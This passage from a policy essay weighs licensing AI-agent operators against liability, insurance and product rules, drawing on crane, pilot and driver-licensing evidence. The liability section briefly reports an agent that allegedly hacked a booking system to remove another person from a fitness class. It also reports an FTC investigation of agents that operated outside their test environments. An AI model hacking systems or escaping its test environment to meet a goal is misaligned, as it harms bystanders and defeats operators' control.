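| Administrative cost | Low, because courts act only after harm | Low in principle, but finding the hobbyist could be expensive |

Liability works well in the firm's case. The firm would bear much of the loss from the botched refunds even without a lawsuit, because it sent its own money to the wrong people. Its main weakness is that nobody there can predict how the agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, though a regulator probably can't either.

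Liability hardly affects the hobbyist. If he has £5,000 in savings, his agent does £1 million of damage, and victims have a one in ten chance of finding him, he can expect to pay about £500, or 0.05% of the harm. Small losses can also escape the courts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Few people would sue over a lost place in a class, and many would never find out why they had lost it.

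Shavell's conditions therefore support some kind of advance rule for the hobbyist, but they don't clearly support an exam, because passing one wouldn't give him the money to pay damages. Registration would make him easier to find, and compulsory insurance would compensate his victims. These measures address the reasons liability fails without requiring a test of competence.

### How far existing law already covers agents

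Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have been telling companies that they can't blame their agents. In Britain, the DRCF's four regulators take this position. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that sell such agents.

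In the United States, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar view on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson thought it was too early for new laws and wanted to see first whether product liability and consumer protection law were enough. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that operated outside their test environments.

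*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Ferguson also said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems following someone's instructions. If he is right, operators matter a good deal, which is a point in favour of licensing them. But he was speaking at a conference, and the cases he had in mind involved AI developers more than ordinary users.

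Some legislatures and courts have ruled out specific defences. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). In June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the argument that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

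Older doctrines could cover much of the rest. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents disrupt liability law less than people assume. An employer is normally liable for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. Customers of the ten-person firm would then have to show only that its agent had wronged them, rather than that the firm had been careless, as ordinary negligence law requires.

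### The gaps

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published by Just Security in December, concludes that liability law still has essential gaps, especially for the developers of AI models. An essay in Noema describes one that favours developers. Under broadly applicable American law, a developer is liable only if it failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that this precaution would have prevented the harm, but few precautions for agents are old enough to be well established.

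A second gap is in hacking law. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. If an agent broke into a computer to get its user a place in a fitness class, the user could truthfully say that he never intended a break-in.

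The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) accepts that liability could work and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

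Europe has a different gap. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a victim of a defective agent won't have to prove that anyone was at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and covers injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. Hennis considers a sales team whose agent wrongly merges customer records, almost exactly what happened at the ten-person firm. The directive would not cover that loss, because the records are work data. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, records renewed calls for a replacement.

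Contracts can also shift the loss onto whoever understands the agent least. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), many technology contracts make the customer bear the risk of an agent's actions, and suppliers typically provide the software "as is". A ten-person firm has little power to negotiate these terms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether small businesses with no technical expertise should carry all these risks, including errors they could not have anticipated. They probably shouldn't, but that is an argument for moving liability towards suppliers rather than for licensing users, because a licence wouldn't change the contract.

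### Insurance

Insurance could solve the problem of firms that can't pay damages. A policy that covers £1 million gives the victims of a data leak something to claim, and the insurer has a reason to charge less to a firm that limits what its agent can spend. Insurers would then do some of an accreditor's work without any new law.

Insurers first have to work out what to charge. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, explains that AI fails in unpredictable ways, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could have foreseen a loss or what caused it. Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once, because a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of firms on the same day.

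Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm with such an exclusion in its general business policy might not notice it until it made a claim.

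Other insurers have started to cover AI. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, checks agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass. So a firm can insure an agent, but it can't assume that its existing policy covers the agent.

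Governments could make insurance compulsory for agents with dangerous permissions, as they do for cars. A firm that no insurer would accept could not then lawfully run such an agent. The requirement would resemble a licence issued by competing insurers. Unlike competing exam issuers, these insurers would lose money if they accepted careless customers who caused accidents.

### The reply to the liability argument

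Supporters of licensing can combine regulation with liability. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), assumes that regulators know too little about individual risks and that liability is too weak because some people escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under those assumptions, using both is generally better than either alone. Regulation sets a minimum that even a penniless operator must meet, and liability encourages richer operators to do more.

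This is a good reply, but Shavell's model supports regulation in general and could just as well justify a compulsory spending limit on the agent. Supporters of an exam still have to show that it would be the best form of regulation.

They can also argue that negligence law needs a standard of care, and that a syllabus would supply one. A judge can't easily decide whether the office manager was careless if nobody has agreed what a careful one does. But a government could publish such a standard without examining anyone. In Britain, a court can consider a driver's failure to follow the Highway Code when deciding who is liable for a crash. A short official code for running agents could work the same way, and it would apply to people who had never taken a test.

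### What occupational licences do to pay and entry

Economists have studied the costs of licensing mostly in ordinary jobs. They can do this because American states often differ in which jobs require a licence.

Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of state borders, where job opportunities are similar but licensing laws differ. They found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared the same occupations in states that license them to different degrees. Licensing raised pay by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. After allowing for improvements in quality, they still estimated a loss equal to 12% of the occupation's total value to workers and consumers.

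These figures probably exaggerate what a licence for agents would do. Many occupational licences require months or years of training, and a course of a few hours would put off far fewer people. The effect on pay is also less relevant, because running an agent is usually a small part of someone's job.

A licence could still be a serious barrier for occasional users. Suppose an accountant would save five hours a year by letting an agent pay her suppliers. She won't take a 10-hour course for that, though someone who runs agents every day will take it without much complaint. A licence would therefore mostly turn away occasional users, who may not cause most of the harm.

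### Midwives and electricians

Licensing might be worth these costs if it improved quality enough, but the evidence on that is mixed. The best-known success is in midwifery. American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold a licence at different times between 1900 and 1940. In a 2016 working paper, D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared deaths before and after each change with deaths in places that had not changed their laws, and estimated that the requirement reduced maternal mortality by 6% to 7%.

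Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park (2014) studied American electricians from 1992 to 2007 in *Life, Limbs, and Licensing* and found that stricter licensing went with higher pay but had no clear effect on injuries. The study looked only at injuries to electricians, so it can't rule out that licensing protected other people from fires caused by bad wiring.

The results for midwives and electricians may differ because a licence adds less when people already have the skill or when something else makes the work safe. Many midwives in 1900 had no formal training, the harm was often fatal, and basic hygiene could prevent some of it. Modern electricians usually learn through long apprenticeships, and building codes and inspections catch some of their mistakes.

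AI agents resemble both midwifery and electrical wiring. Most people who run agents have had no training, like the early midwives, and a few simple habits might prevent a good share of the damage. But developers can also build many of those habits into the product, much as building codes require safety features in wiring. Licensing midwives was probably worthwhile partly because nobody could build safe habits into childbirth in the same way. Crane operators are a closer comparison than either, because they control a powerful machine.

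### Ten hours each

The cost of a course depends mainly on how many people have to take it. The table is based on a 10-hour course, a 1,800-hour working year and a value of £20 for an hour of someone's time.

| Who needs the licence | Total hours | In working years | Value of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million operators | 10 million | About 5,600 | £200 million |
| A billion users | 10 billion | About 5.6 million | £200 billion |

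These figures leave out exam fees, the cost of checking licences and the value of what people would have done with agents if the course had not put them off.

The course costs £200 of each person's time and, on the earlier invented estimate, a licence prevents 6% of accidental harm. The course therefore pays for itself within a year only if accidents would otherwise cost more than about £3,300 a year per licence holder, because 6% of that is roughly £200. If the benefit lasted five years, the break-even figure would fall to about £670 a year.

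An agent that can spend a firm's money without limit could plausibly do that much damage on average, but an assistant that drafts emails and summarises reports almost certainly doesn't. Licensing all users would therefore cost far more than it saved, while licensing a million operators with dangerous permissions might be worth the cost if the exam worked.

The supporters' best reply to the argument about cost is that none of the more careful proposals would license everyone who uses a chatbot. If only one in a thousand of the billion users had permissions dangerous enough to need a licence, the cost would fall from £200 billion to £200 million. Firms could reduce it further by having one licence holder approve everyone's agents.

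However, a narrow licence may not stay narrow. After a widely reported accident, legislators would find it easier to extend an existing licence requirement to more people than to create a new one. Training companies would profit from longer courses, and people who had already passed the exam would lose little if it became harder for newcomers. A law could limit this expansion by listing the permissions that need a licence and requiring a new vote to add any others.

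### Would licences protect incumbents?

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), calls a licence inherently anti-competitive and a means of enriching established companies. He draws on experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. He thinks the commercial licences have come to serve the companies that hold them better than they serve the public. Broadcasters were supposed to provide competition and a diversity of voices in return for their licences, but over time they got many of those conditions weakened or removed.

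He was criticising a proposal to license the largest AI developers, so his argument applies less directly to operators. Broadcast licences are valuable to their holders because only a limited number of stations can broadcast in one area. But a government could give an operator's licence to everyone who passed the exam, so the bookkeeper would gain no monopoly from hers.

Larger firms could still benefit, because a bank can employ specialists to handle the paperwork and a new competitor can't. AI companies might also support a licence that their own business customers could easily get but users of free open-weight models could not. Ferguson has raised a similar concern about regulation in general, saying that lawmakers shouldn't listen only to established companies about how to regulate them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the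 sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while also seeking exemptions from competition law.

However, suspicious motives don't make a rule bad. Established carmakers may well prefer strict crash tests because small rivals struggle to pass them, but the tests still save lives. The charge is a good reason to keep the industry from writing the exam, but a weaker reason to have no exam at all.

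The former FCC chairman instead proposes setting standards for a product's effects. He gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that emitted a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet FCC limits on interference, but nobody needed a licence to use it.

### The right to compute

The argument from liberty would apply even if a licence were cheap. A computer is a tool for thinking, writing and earning a living, and agents are becoming the ordinary way to use one. On this view, licensing agents is more like licensing books than licensing cars. People would have to identify themselves and satisfy an official before they could use the tool, and a government could take the tool away from its critics. People would also have to trust someone with their identity data, which AI companies already collect from some users.

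Montana has put part of this argument into law. Under its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, state and local governments can restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act links this protection to the rights to property and free expression.

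A licence for all AI users would almost certainly fail that test in Montana. A licence for agents that can move other people's money would have a better chance, because the Act recognises protecting the public from fraud and deception as a compelling interest. But the state would still have to show that the licence was necessary, and the existing proposals offer no evidence that their exams reduce harm.

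The Act cannot stop Congress from creating a federal licence, because federal law overrides state law. Although it is the best-known law against restricting computers, it also requires precautions in advance for some uses of AI. An organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, must draw up a policy for managing the risks.

Supporters of licensing can reply that liberty has never included a right to take unlimited risks with other people's property. The customers whose records the agent merged did not agree to the risk the firm took. Most people accept driving licences for the same reason, although many also depend on driving in their lives and work. This reply is convincing for agents that act on other people's accounts. It doesn't justify requiring a licence for someone whose agent reorganises her own files, since she would bear the loss herself.

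### Free speech and exams

In the United States, a licence would also face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts there are particularly suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak, and of licences that officials can refuse for any reason they like.

Courts have extended some of this protection to software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

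Publishing a program is different from running one, though. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but held that the government can still regulate what the code does. Transferring money is conduct, even when an agent does it by following written instructions, whereas researching and drafting a political leaflet is much closer to speech. A licence for particular permissions, such as making payments, would therefore be easier to defend than a licence for using agents at all.

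Cases about ordinary occupations support the same distinction but don't settle it. Mississippi's surveying board tried to stop the company Vizaline from using software to turn written descriptions of land into maps, because it had no surveyor's licence. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that licensing laws are not exempt from the First Amendment and sent the case back. In 2024 a different appeals court let North Carolina require a surveyor's licence from a drone photographer who wanted to sell maps with measurements, treating the rule as mainly a regulation of professional conduct.

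The closest precedent for an operator's exam may be the written test about the city that Charleston, South Carolina, required paid tour guides to pass. In 2020 an appeals court struck the requirement down, partly because the city had not shown that it had seriously tried less restrictive measures first. Another appeals court had upheld a similar rule in New Orleans in 2014, so the law is unsettled. But a state that required an exam for people who use agents in research or writing, without first trying liability, insurance or a published code, could lose in court for the same reason.

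## Do tests and licences reduce accidents? Cranes, aircraft and cars

The estimate for accidents still needs a realistic figure for the licence effect, the share of preventable harm that a licence removes among its holders. Nobody has measured this for AI agents, because nobody has licensed their operators. Cranes, aircraft and cars are probably the best comparisons, because they are powerful machines that can kill bystanders and governments have tested their operators for long enough to see whether accidents fell.

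### Cranes: an outside exam replaces the employer's word

For decades, American construction firms decided for themselves who could run a crane. Federal rules required only that operators be qualified by training or experience. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)'s *Cranes and Derricks Standard* (2010) requires most operators to pass a written and a practical exam. An accredited testing organisation can give the exam, or the employer can if an independent auditor checks its programme. The certificate lasts five years. Where a state or city has its own licence that meets federal standards, operators need that instead.

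OSHA relied mainly on a committee of people from the industry, who blamed many serious accidents on operators who didn't know how to deal with hazards such as power lines and overloading. Some firms argued for training instead of certification. OSHA answered that somebody had to check whether the training had worked. Homebuilders and other trade groups then asked to certify their own operators, and OSHA refused because most small construction firms wouldn't know how to design a reliable test. The ten-person firm would have the same problem if a law required it to test its own bookkeeper.

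OSHA also rejected an easier certificate for low-risk lifts. It argued that wind or soft ground can make a routine lift dangerous, so even occasional operators need the full set of skills. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because a spending limit of £500 a day still holds when something unexpected happens.

The exam requirement took full effect only in November 2018. Employers originally had until November 2014 to get their operators certified, but OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2014) extended the deadline by three years, and OSHA later added another year. By the final deadline, OSHA had also brought back the employer's judgement. According to OSHA's *Appendix A*, which explains the 2018 changes, the employer must train the operator, make sure he is certified, and then evaluate whether he can handle the particular crane and job.

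### Crane deaths before and after the rule

The most detailed evaluation is the US National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations*, published in 2026. It uses national records of crane deaths in construction from 1997 to 2024, except for 2019 and 2022, for which the government withheld the figures.

Crane accidents killed about 36 construction workers a year up to 2010 and 17.4 a year afterwards, a fall of 51%. Deaths had already been falling by about 4% a year before the rule, so some of that improvement would have happened without it.

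The researchers therefore used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change forward to estimate what would probably have happened without the change. If the change worked, the later figures should depart from that trend. The researchers found no statistically significant departure in 2010, when OSHA issued the rule, or in 2018, when it came into full force.

By a rough calculation, the trend alone could explain most of the fall in deaths. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, and a fall of 4% a year over that time comes to about 44%, which would have reduced deaths from 36 a year to about 20. The actual figure was about three lower, and that difference could be due to the rule, the slump in construction after 2008 or chance.

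The study is better evidence that making the exam compulsory nationwide added little than that certification is useless. A national exam had existed since 1996, and many operators took it because their employers, customers or insurers wanted them to. McCann and Gittleman's *Crane-Related Deaths in Construction and Recommendations for Their Prevention* counted 15 states that already required a certificate or licence before the federal rule. If certification saved lives, it may have done so gradually, as part of the 4% trend.

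The study could also have missed a modest effect. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* predicted that the whole rule, which also covered power lines and ground conditions, would prevent 22 deaths a year. A sudden fall of that size would have been obvious, but a fall of two deaths a year would have been hard to distinguish from chance. When about 20 people die in a typical year, the total often varies by four or five through chance alone.

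Occupational Health & Safety's *Crane Certification Improves Jobsite Safety, Workforce Competency, Report* (2026) states that the NCCCO Foundation paid for the research. The foundation is linked to the main organisation that certifies American crane operators, so it had good reason to hope the results would favour certification. This makes the failure to find an effect on deaths more believable.

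The study's survey of 376 people in the industry deserves less weight. About 91% agreed that working with certified people makes a site safer, but the researchers recruited largely from a mailing list of some 42,500 certified workers. People who have paid and studied for a certificate may be inclined to see it favourably. Operators also said certification had made them more confident, especially at spotting hazards and reading the charts that show how much a crane can lift, though greater confidence helps only if their skill has grown too.

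### Ontario and California

Supporters of certification usually cite two places where deaths fell much further. Ontario, Canada, made training and certification compulsory from 1979. The National Safety Council quotes a fall in deaths of nearly 81%. OSHA reports 85 deaths in the ten years before the change and 51 in the 24 years after it, a fall from 8.5 a year to about 2.1, or 75%.

Construction in Ontario was becoming safer in general, but crane deaths fell faster than other construction deaths. In OSHA's figures, crane deaths fell from 19.8% of all construction deaths to 9.6%, which means that other construction deaths fell by about 42%. If crane deaths had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about five a year instead of two.

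This is the best evidence for licensing crane operators, but it covers training as well as exams. New operators in Ontario normally complete an apprenticeship, with classes and a set number of working hours, before they take the written and practical tests. Cranes may also have improved faster than other building equipment. One trade association credited Ontario's power to fine individual workers, but OSHA pointed out that those fines began only in 1990. OSHA also acknowledged that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

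California required crane operators to be certified from June 2005. NCCCO's *California Crane Fatalities Drop After Certification Introduced* (2008) reports that deaths fell from 10 in the three years before the requirement to two in the three years after, the 80% fall that supporters quote. Injury cases fell from 30 to 13.

The numbers are small, but the difference is probably not just luck. If nothing had changed, 12 deaths would split as unevenly as 10 and two only about 4% of the time. The bigger problem is that there is no comparison with what was happening elsewhere, and California's building boom was ending during the later period. Accidents in which a load hit someone fell from 22 to three, but overturned cranes went from six to seven. That is odd, because certification is meant to teach operators to read load charts and set up a crane properly, which should help to prevent overturning.

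Cho, Boafo and colleagues (2017), in *Impact analysis of the new OSHA cranes and derricks regulations*, compared American crane accidents from 2002 to 2010 with those in 2011 and 2012. They found no significant link between the 2010 rule and the frequency of accidents, although some types became less common. The finding is weak evidence against licensing, because the data end before the exam became compulsory. At most, the comparison tests the rule's other requirements.

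### What a certificate leaves out

OSHA brought back the employer's judgement after asking the industry how it chose operators. It spoke to builders, crane rental companies, insurers and others in more than 40 visits, calls and meetings. OSHA reports that none of the company representatives would let someone run a crane just because they had a certificate. Most hadn't realised that the 2010 rule would allow this.

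They saw the certificate as proof of basic skills, such as reading load charts and recognising common hazards. They thought less of the practical test, because candidates take it without a real load or the conditions of a working site. Companies usually started new operators on smaller cranes and simple lifts, with an experienced colleague to help them, and took one to three years to qualify them fully.

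A practical exam in a simulated firm could avoid some of this weakness, because an examiner can safely give a beginner a realistic backlog of refunds, but can't safely let a beginner swing a heavy steel beam over a crowded site. But passing a realistic test doesn't guarantee that someone will keep working the way they did in the test. A trainer told the National Safety Council that newly certified signallers, who direct the crane from the ground, learn the standard hand signals and then use whatever signals a veteran operator prefers. The bookkeeper could likewise pass her exam and then drop her careful habits because the office manager wants the refunds finished by lunchtime.

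Many crane deaths also have little to do with the person at the controls. McCann and Gittleman examined 632 deaths from 1992 to 2006. Falling crane arms killed 64 people, 36 of them while workers were taking the arm apart. Loads hit and killed 132 people, 42 of whom weren't doing crane work. A better operator might have saved some of them, but so might a barrier or a better site plan. The operator share for cranes is therefore well below 100%, and many deaths would still happen even with a perfect exam.

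Other countries' licences have similar limits. New South Wales in Australia licenses crane operators, but SafeWork NSW's *Crane safety in construction technical report* found that human error often caused incidents. Experts there suggested recording each operator's experience, introducing several levels of licence and checking that operators know the machine they will use.

### Safer needles and one-day courses

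Evidence from other workplaces suggests that changing the equipment is usually a better way to prevent accidents than changing the worker. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015. Measures aimed at organisations were generally more effective than those aimed at individuals, and redesigning equipment was the most effective, especially when workers didn't have to choose to use it.

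One study in the review found that needlestick injuries fell by 51% when a hospital replaced its ordinary needles with safer ones. In another hospital, where staff could still use the old devices, injuries fell by only 22%. Building a refund limit into an agent is like replacing the needles, while making the limit optional is like leaving the old ones available. These results support product approval more than licensing.

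The review has limited relevance to certificates. The National Safety Council cites it as finding little evidence that certification alone reduces injuries, but that finding concerns "soft regulation", which covers voluntary steps by companies, such as adopting an international safety standard. The only randomised trial in that category tested advice from consultants to firms, rather than exams for operators, and found no significant effect. The review's findings on laws are more useful. New laws had small to moderate effects at best, and two studies found that rules with no evidence behind them didn't appear to reduce injuries.

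Training can work when it deals with one specific danger. Ontario required construction workers who could fall from a height to take a standard course lasting about a day. Injury rates from falls then dropped by 19%, according to OHS Canada's *Injuries from falls from heights dropped after Ontario made training standardized*. The lead researcher considered this drop typical of a well-planned programme. But a review of 17 construction studies found no significant reduction in non-fatal injuries from safety training, according to *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries*.

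The 19% is the reduction in all such injuries, so it corresponds to the operator share, the licence effect and coverage multiplied together, not to the licence effect alone. If the course reached everyone and workers' own behaviour could have prevented half of the injuries, the licence effect would be 0.19 ÷ 0.5, or 0.38. That is high, but the safety rules in this course are easier to teach and check than those in a course on agents would be. Workers can be told to clip on a harness, and a supervisor can see from the ground whether they have.

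### How pilot licences work

A pilot's licence combines several requirements that deal with different risks. The table shows the main American rules for a private pilot and, for each, what a similar rule for AI agents might be.

| Requirement | Private pilots in the United States | Possible rule for agent operators |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A multiple-choice exam on subjects such as weather, navigation and air law | Questions on permissions, privacy law and how to stop an agent |
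| Flight test | An examiner questions the candidate and then flies with them | A practical exam in a simulated firm |
| Hours | At least 40, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone | A minimum number of supervised tasks |
| Ratings | Separate approval for each type of jet or large aircraft | Separate approval for agents that make payments |
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers, and a review every two years | A recent rehearsal of the stop procedure |
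| Medical fitness | A medical certificate or, since 2017, a simpler alternative | None |

Researchers can't easily test whether this whole system works, because governments everywhere license pilots and there is no unlicensed group to compare them with. But researchers can study what happens when a government changes one requirement.

### 1,500 hours

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. The aircraft was flying too slowly, and the captain reacted to the stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of pushing it down. Congress responded with a law that raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots from 250 flight hours to 1,500, starting in 2013. Military pilots and graduates of some aviation courses need fewer.

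Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the new minimum would not have stopped either from flying. The law also led to better training in stall recovery, which dealt with the actual mistake.

American passenger airlines then had no crash that killed more than one person until January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. But more than four years of that period came before the 1,500-hour minimum took effect, and fatal airline crashes are too rare for us to tell whether the minimum helped.

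*Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith et al., 2016) used training records to compare pilots whom regional airlines hired before and after the law. The later recruits had more flying hours but did no better in the airlines' training courses, and did worse on some measures. One possible reason is that many pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, which is poor preparation for flying a jet with a crew.

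Long experience seems to reduce crashes. Guohua Li and colleagues (2003) followed 3,306 American commuter and air taxi pilots for about ten years. Those who started with 5,000 to 9,999 flight hours had a 57% lower risk of crashing than those with fewer than 5,000, and hours beyond 10,000 made little difference. Some of this gap may exist because weaker pilots leave the profession. The study doesn't support a cut-off at 1,500 hours in particular.

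A union asked OSHA to require crane operators to have 1,000 hours of experience or training before taking the certification exam, because the exam didn't test judgement or unusual conditions. OSHA refused, partly because the union hadn't explained why 1,000 was the right number or what should count towards it. A rule that agent operators must complete 100 hours of practice would have the same problem, because someone could spend all 100 watching an agent summarise documents and learn nothing about payments.

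### Relaxing the medical rules

The United States has also relaxed one part of the licence. Since May 2017, a scheme called BasicMed has let many private pilots of small aircraft fly without a medical certificate from an aviation doctor. Instead, they can see any licensed doctor every four years and take an online medical course every two. The Federal Aviation Administration later told Congress that it had detected no difference in accident risk between these pilots and those who still held the ordinary medical certificate for private flying.

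This suggests that the older requirement was stricter than it needed to be, at least for these pilots. But everyone in the scheme must have held a full medical certificate at some point since 2006, so the result doesn't show that medical checks are useless. Illness also causes only a small share of crashes in small aircraft, so no medical rule could have made much difference to the total. Similarly, spending an hour of an AI agent licence exam on a rare type of accident couldn't make much difference to the total number of accidents.

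The result is also a reason to review each part of a licence separately. A government that introduced an exam for agent operators could drop one part of it in some regions for a year and see whether accidents increased there. Regulators rarely do this, because they take the blame if something goes wrong and get little credit for saving people time.

### Driver education

The best evidence comes from cars, because researchers have run randomised trials of driver training. Around 1980, a project in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to a long driving course, a short one or none. The long course included simulators, practice on a closed track and driving on real roads. Adrian Lund and colleagues (1986) reanalysed the results and found that teenagers assigned to the long course were more likely to get a licence and also more likely to crash.

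The course got students onto the road sooner, at an age when driving is especially dangerous, but it probably didn't make them worse drivers. Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan (2001) reviewed this trial along with one from Australia and one from New Zealand, and found no evidence that driver education in schools reduced crashes. In the New Zealand trial, students who took the course got their licences after an average of 111 days, compared with 300 days for the others.

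Courses for drivers who already have a licence don't seem to reduce crashes much either. Katharine Ker and colleagues (2005) combined the results of 19 randomised trials and found 2% fewer crashes among drivers who received the extra education, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some training may do harm by making people overconfident. Norway introduced compulsory training in driving on slippery roads in 1979. An evaluation by Alf Glad (1988) found that young men had more accidents on slippery roads afterwards. They may have felt able to drive faster without having the skill to do so safely. A course on running agents could have a similar result if it led the bookkeeper to decide that she no longer needed a refund limit.

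Other studies found fewer accidents among trained drivers. Duane Shell and colleagues (2015) studied about 150,000 teenage drivers in Nebraska, where families could choose between a driving course and a log of supervised practice. In their first year of driving, 11.1% of those who took the course crashed, compared with 12.9% of the others. But careful families may have been more likely to choose the course. According to Dyreborg and colleagues, a study of drivers at one company in Sweden found that training reduced their accidents over two years. Paying each group of drivers a bonus that shrank whenever one of them caused an accident also reduced accidents, but it gave drivers a reason not to report them.

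### Restricting new drivers

Many places now use graduated licensing, which lets new drivers take on risks in stages. A learner drives only with a supervisor. After passing a test, the driver can drive unsupervised, but usually not late at night or with several teenage passengers, because young drivers are most likely to die in these situations. A full licence comes later. New Zealand introduced graduated licensing in 1987, and American states followed from the mid-1990s.

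Graduated licensing has had better results than driver education. Kelly Russell and colleagues (2011) reviewed 34 evaluations and found that crashes fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, the typical fall in the first year was about 15% for all crashes and 21% for crashes that injured someone. The evaluations were not randomised trials, but the consistency across places is encouraging.

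Graduated licensing may, however, increase fatal crashes among older teenagers. Scott Masten and colleagues (2011) studied fatal crashes in the United States from 1986 to 2007. States with strong graduated licensing had 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. The difference for all drivers aged 16 to 19 was not significant. In many states the restrictions apply only to people under 18, so some teenagers may wait until 18 and then start driving with no restrictions and little experience.

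Pinar Karaca-Mandic and Greg Ridgeway (2010) tried to work out whether graduated licensing makes teenagers drive more safely or only makes them drive less. They concluded that it reduces crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by reducing how much these teenagers drive, particularly at night. They found no sign that it made the teenagers better drivers afterwards.

### Does restriction work better than instruction?

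For new drivers, the evidence is stronger for restrictions than for training courses. A night-time driving restriction can prevent crashes simply by keeping teenagers at home, while a course works only if drivers learn something, remember it and use it when they are in a hurry.

But restrictions prevent useful activity, which crash statistics don't measure. A teenager kept at home by a driving restriction can't get to an evening job, and an agent that isn't allowed to pay refunds can't clear a backlog of them. A fair comparison would count this lost work as well as the prevented mistakes. Restrictions are most useful when they block the few uses that cause most of the harm and allow the rest.

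The crane companies that OSHA interviewed teach new operators and also limit them to easy lifts until they have shown what they can do. A graduated licence for agents could work in a similar way. A bookkeeper might start with an agent that prepares refunds for her to approve, then move to one that can pay up to £200 a day, and later to £2,000. Software could enforce each limit, whereas a car doesn't stop a 16-year-old from driving at hours their licence forbids.

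Her progress should depend on completed tasks instead of time, because otherwise she could just wait, as some teenagers seem to do. The rule for testing agents over many trials would apply here too. If she and her agent handled 300 refunds without a mistake, the firm could be about 95% confident that their combined error rate was below 1%. That would be better evidence than a multiple-choice exam, and the firm would get useful work done during the test. The sample would have to include some difficult refunds, because success with easy ones would be weak evidence that the pair could handle harder ones.

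### How far agents resemble these machines

These studies suggest that a short course and exam would have a fairly small licence effect. School driving courses seem to have had almost no effect, and any effect of the national crane exam was too small to detect. Ontario's apprenticeships for crane operators and its course on one well-understood danger did much better. For an agent exam with no restrictions attached, a licence effect of 0.1 is a more reasonable guess than the 0.25 in the earlier example. That change would lower the estimated reduction in accidents from 6% to 2.4% and raise the break-even point for a 10-hour course from about £3,300 of accidents a year per licence holder to about £8,300.

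Even that guess assumes that what works for cranes, aircraft and cars also works for agents, and there are three important differences.

Cranes, aircraft and cars change slowly, so the skills people are tested on stay useful for years. A crane operator who learned to read a load chart in 2012 can still use that skill, and a new car handles much like the old one. An agent can behave differently after its developer replaces the underlying AI model, even if its name and interface stay the same. The bookkeeper's 300 correct refunds would then be weaker evidence, because they partly reflect a model she no longer uses. Aviation requires pilots to earn ratings for particular types of aircraft, but those types last for decades. A rating for each new AI model could be out of date before most people had earned it.

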